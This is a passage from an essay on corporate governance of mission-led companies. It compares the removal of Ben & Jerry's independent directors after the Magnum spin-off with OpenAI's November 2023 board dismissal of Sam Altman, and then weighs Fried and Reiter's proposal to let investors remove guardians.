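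That December, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, but kept 19.9 percent of it, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. During the spin-off, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's new code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

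The founding documents had protected the directors from removal by the owner, but a new eligibility rule had almost the same effect as removing them. A contract that protects a mission guardian should therefore also stop the owner from changing who can serve, for how long, and on what conditions.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The contract therefore made the directors responsible for the mission without giving them a clear right to sue the owner over it. They may still challenge the new eligibility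 rules, and they may sue in their own names over missed payments, which they put at $2.5 million owed to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for the almond farmers.

This complicates the more hopeful view in van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025), which was written before the spin-off was complete. She found that the directors' seats had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. The seats lasted 25 years, but the independent directors lost them within about two months of the spin-off. The only claims that survived Castel's ruling in full concern definite promises of money.

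Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. Meanwhile, Magnum has filed claims against Mittal, alleging that she channeled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this a campaign to intimidate her, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Eslinger (2026) reports in *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* that a California judge said in October he was unlikely to dismiss those claims.

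The founders want to separate the brand from Magnum through an employee-ownership plan. Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. The brand is still politically active under its new owner. In August its staff spelled out "Fudge Fascism" in Washington to promote a new flavor, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). Cohen nevertheless says the brand has shied away from criticizing the Trump administration. Magnum has gained much more influence over who directs the brand's activism.

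### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much broader formal power than those at Ben & Jerry's, because they controlled the whole business and elected the nonprofit's board themselves. Microsoft had no vote on who ran the company.

The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday, November 17, the other four used their majority to dismiss Altman on a video call and remove him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND. Brockman resigned in protest. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave no examples, and named the technology chief, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before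 the public did.

People still disagree about whether this was a decision about safety. Press accounts described directors who feared that Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly. He had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the next board, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

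At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. This supports the explanation the board gave at the time, though the jury never had to decide whether it was true. Trust and safety are also hard to separate on such a board, because part-time directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a release is safe. According to a Wall Street Journal account that Fried and Reiter cite, the directors learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only afterward.

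OpenAI's managers and investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the directors stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

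Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research group. Microsoft already had the computers and a license to much of OpenAI's technology, so people who moved could have resumed their work there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

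The employees also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. If the company collapsed or Thrive withdrew, they would lose the chance to sell at that price. This does not prove they signed for the money, since many admired Altman and the board had told them almost nothing about why it removed him.

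On November 22 OpenAI announced Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board the following March. Sutskever and Murati later left to found their own companies.

### The resources that mattered

In both disputes, the directors lost even though the investors could not outvote them. The table compares the leverage each side had.

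| Resource | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Independent directors held nine of eleven seats until the owner changed the eligibility rules | The four directors who dismissed Altman had a majority throughout |
| Staff | Employees answered to a chief executive whom Unilever appointed | About nine in ten threatened to leave |
| Cash | Unilever controlled budgets and donations | Microsoft could fund the same work elsewhere, and Thrive was due to buy employees' shares |
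| Contracts | Directors had a veto over licensing, but could not stop Unilever's sale to Zinger | Investors had accepted that the mission came first, but employees were free to leave |
| Publicity | The announcement embarrassed Unilever and also brought counterboycotts | The directors explained little, while Altman's supporters campaigned openly |

Unilever won mainly because it owned Ben & Jerry's and controlled the cash. It could transfer the Israeli business, settle with Zinger, stop the donations and finally spin off the whole division. The directors' best resource was publicity, which made the dispute damaging for Unilever but also gave it a reason to get rid of them.

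At OpenAI the staff were decisive. Tallarita sees the episode as evidence of the overwhelming force of the profit motive, acting through investors such as Microsoft and Thrive. The sequence of events suggests this is only part of the explanation. Investors lobbied all weekend without persuading the board, which gave way only after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. But Microsoft's offer made that threat believable by giving the employees somewhere to go together.

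This fits the account in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* better. "Amoral drift" is Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for public companies gradually shedding their social commitments. Suppose a company gives up some profit to pollute less. A bidder can offer shareholders a high price for their shares, planning to recover the cost by polluting more. Directors who want to keep control may therefore choose to pollute more before any bidder appears. They may also believe, sometimes wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

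The usual defenses against mission drift take power away from shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or putting a foundation in charge. They don't limit the power of employees and suppliers who own a stake in a developer's future profits, whom the Harvard chapter calls "superstakeholders". Either group can do severe damage by leaving. OpenAI's directors were well protected from shareholder votes, but they had no protection against employees resigning en masse.

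Ben & Jerry's fits the theory less neatly. Its guardians became more willing to fight the owner over time instead of drifting toward profit, and the owner eventually replaced them. A company's mission can weaken because its guardians give in or because someone removes those who refuse.

Tallarita adds that protecting a board from investors does not ensure that the board stays faithful to the mission. He wants developers to give outsiders the power and incentive to enforce the mission, and to disclose as much as public companies do. More disclosure might also have helped OpenAI's directors, since few outsiders could support their decision without seeing any of the evidence behind it.

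### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Fried and Reiter share the usual worry that guardians on mission-led boards will do too little, but they also worry that guardians may do too much. They argue that a guardian who chooses her own successor and owns no shares is an agent without a principal. She loses nothing if a decision goes badly, and no bonus can reward her for benefiting humanity because nobody can measure that benefit. She may therefore harm both investors and her own mission, which they call "double trouble".

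Ben & Jerry's directors wanted the ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger ended up with permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's directors reportedly thought Altman was unsafe, but he stayed while most of them left, followed later by several safety-minded researchers. It is harder to establish that the directors' action backfired at OpenAI, because its safety committee has since requested two model delays and nobody knows how the company would have behaved if the board had never acted.

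Hershey, the chocolate maker, and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk have operated with little conflict under the control of a charitable trust and a foundation, respectively. Fried and Reiter are not reassured by these examples, because the trust and the foundation need company profits to pay for a school and for medical research, so they usually want what other shareholders want. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, may have to give up profits to fulfill its purpose.

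Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians. Investors would rarely need to use it, since the threat of dismissal would discourage guardians from acting unreasonably. Fried told Gioino that guardians could still push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He and Reiter think investors would hesitate to use the switch if humanity were truly in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention.

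Fried and Reiter published this in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's prospectus, and used Anthropic as their model. According to the prospectus, investors cannot end the trust unless all seven founders agree. Even the earlier rule may have been less useful to investors than it seemed. Fried and Reiter note that each founder appeared to own slightly less than 2 percent of Anthropic, which would give the seven nearly 14 percent together. If votes matched ownership, the founders needed a little over 1 percent more to block the switch at the reported threshold of 85 percent. Since Amazon's and Google's shares did not count, the founders may already have had enough votes.

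Fried was also, as the paper discloses, an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses. The paper is mainly about risks to investors, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off if investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians.

### Replies to Fried and Reiter

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have had two breakdowns in about 36 combined years of operating this way, 25 of them at Ben & Jerry's. That is one breakdown every 18 years, but with only two events, the record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every five years to one every 150. The сalculation also treats the companies as alike, which they are not. The cases show that guardians can fail badly,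 but they are too few and too different to give a reliable estimate of how often.

The stakes are also higher at an AI developer than at an ice cream company. If OpenAI's board had destroyed the company in 2023, its investors and staff would have lost about $86 billion, going by the planned share sale. For the public, that loss would have been worth it if it had cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 0.86 percentage points. An arrangement that hurts investors can therefore still benefit everyone else. But closing OpenAI would not by itself have achieved that reduction, because 700 people were ready to continue the work at Microsoft. Fried and Reiter similarly warn that developers without guardians will rush to take up whatever a more cautious developer abandons. Guardians at one company can do little about a danger that its competitors are also creating.

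Poor execution may explain much of what went wrong in 2023. The directors had no successor who would support them, did not warn their most important partner, and gave the staff no convincing explanation. They could have suspended Altman while an outside law firm investigated, and told employees what the firm was examining. Fried and Reiter could reply that people who answer to nobody should be expected to show bad judgment, but investor-elected boards sometimes dismiss chief executives clumsily too. The power to remove these directors afterward would not have made them better prepared. It might have made them more careful or stopped them from questioning Altman at all.

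The most important objection for safety is that investors may use an override just when the public needs the guardians. Investors have the strongest reason to dismiss guardians who block the release of a very profitable model, and such a model may also be unusually dangerous. Fried and Reiter's answer depends on investors recognizing the danger. But the evidence will probably be uncertain, and investors who stand to gain billions of dollars will find it easy to believe that the guardians are being unreasonable.

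The threat also affects guardians before anyone votes. Fried told Gioino that he expects them to "back off" when investors strongly object. The threat protects investors from reckless guardians but also discourages careful ones from ordering an expensive delay.

OpenAI already has a weaker kind of override. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, but the foundation chooses the replacements. On a nine-member board, investors could dismiss three directors they considered reckless. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite", since the foundation could appoint people with the same views. This limit benefits the public because investors can punish individual directors without taking control of safety decisions. The arrangement would not have saved the 2023 board, because its opponents won without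 casting a vote.
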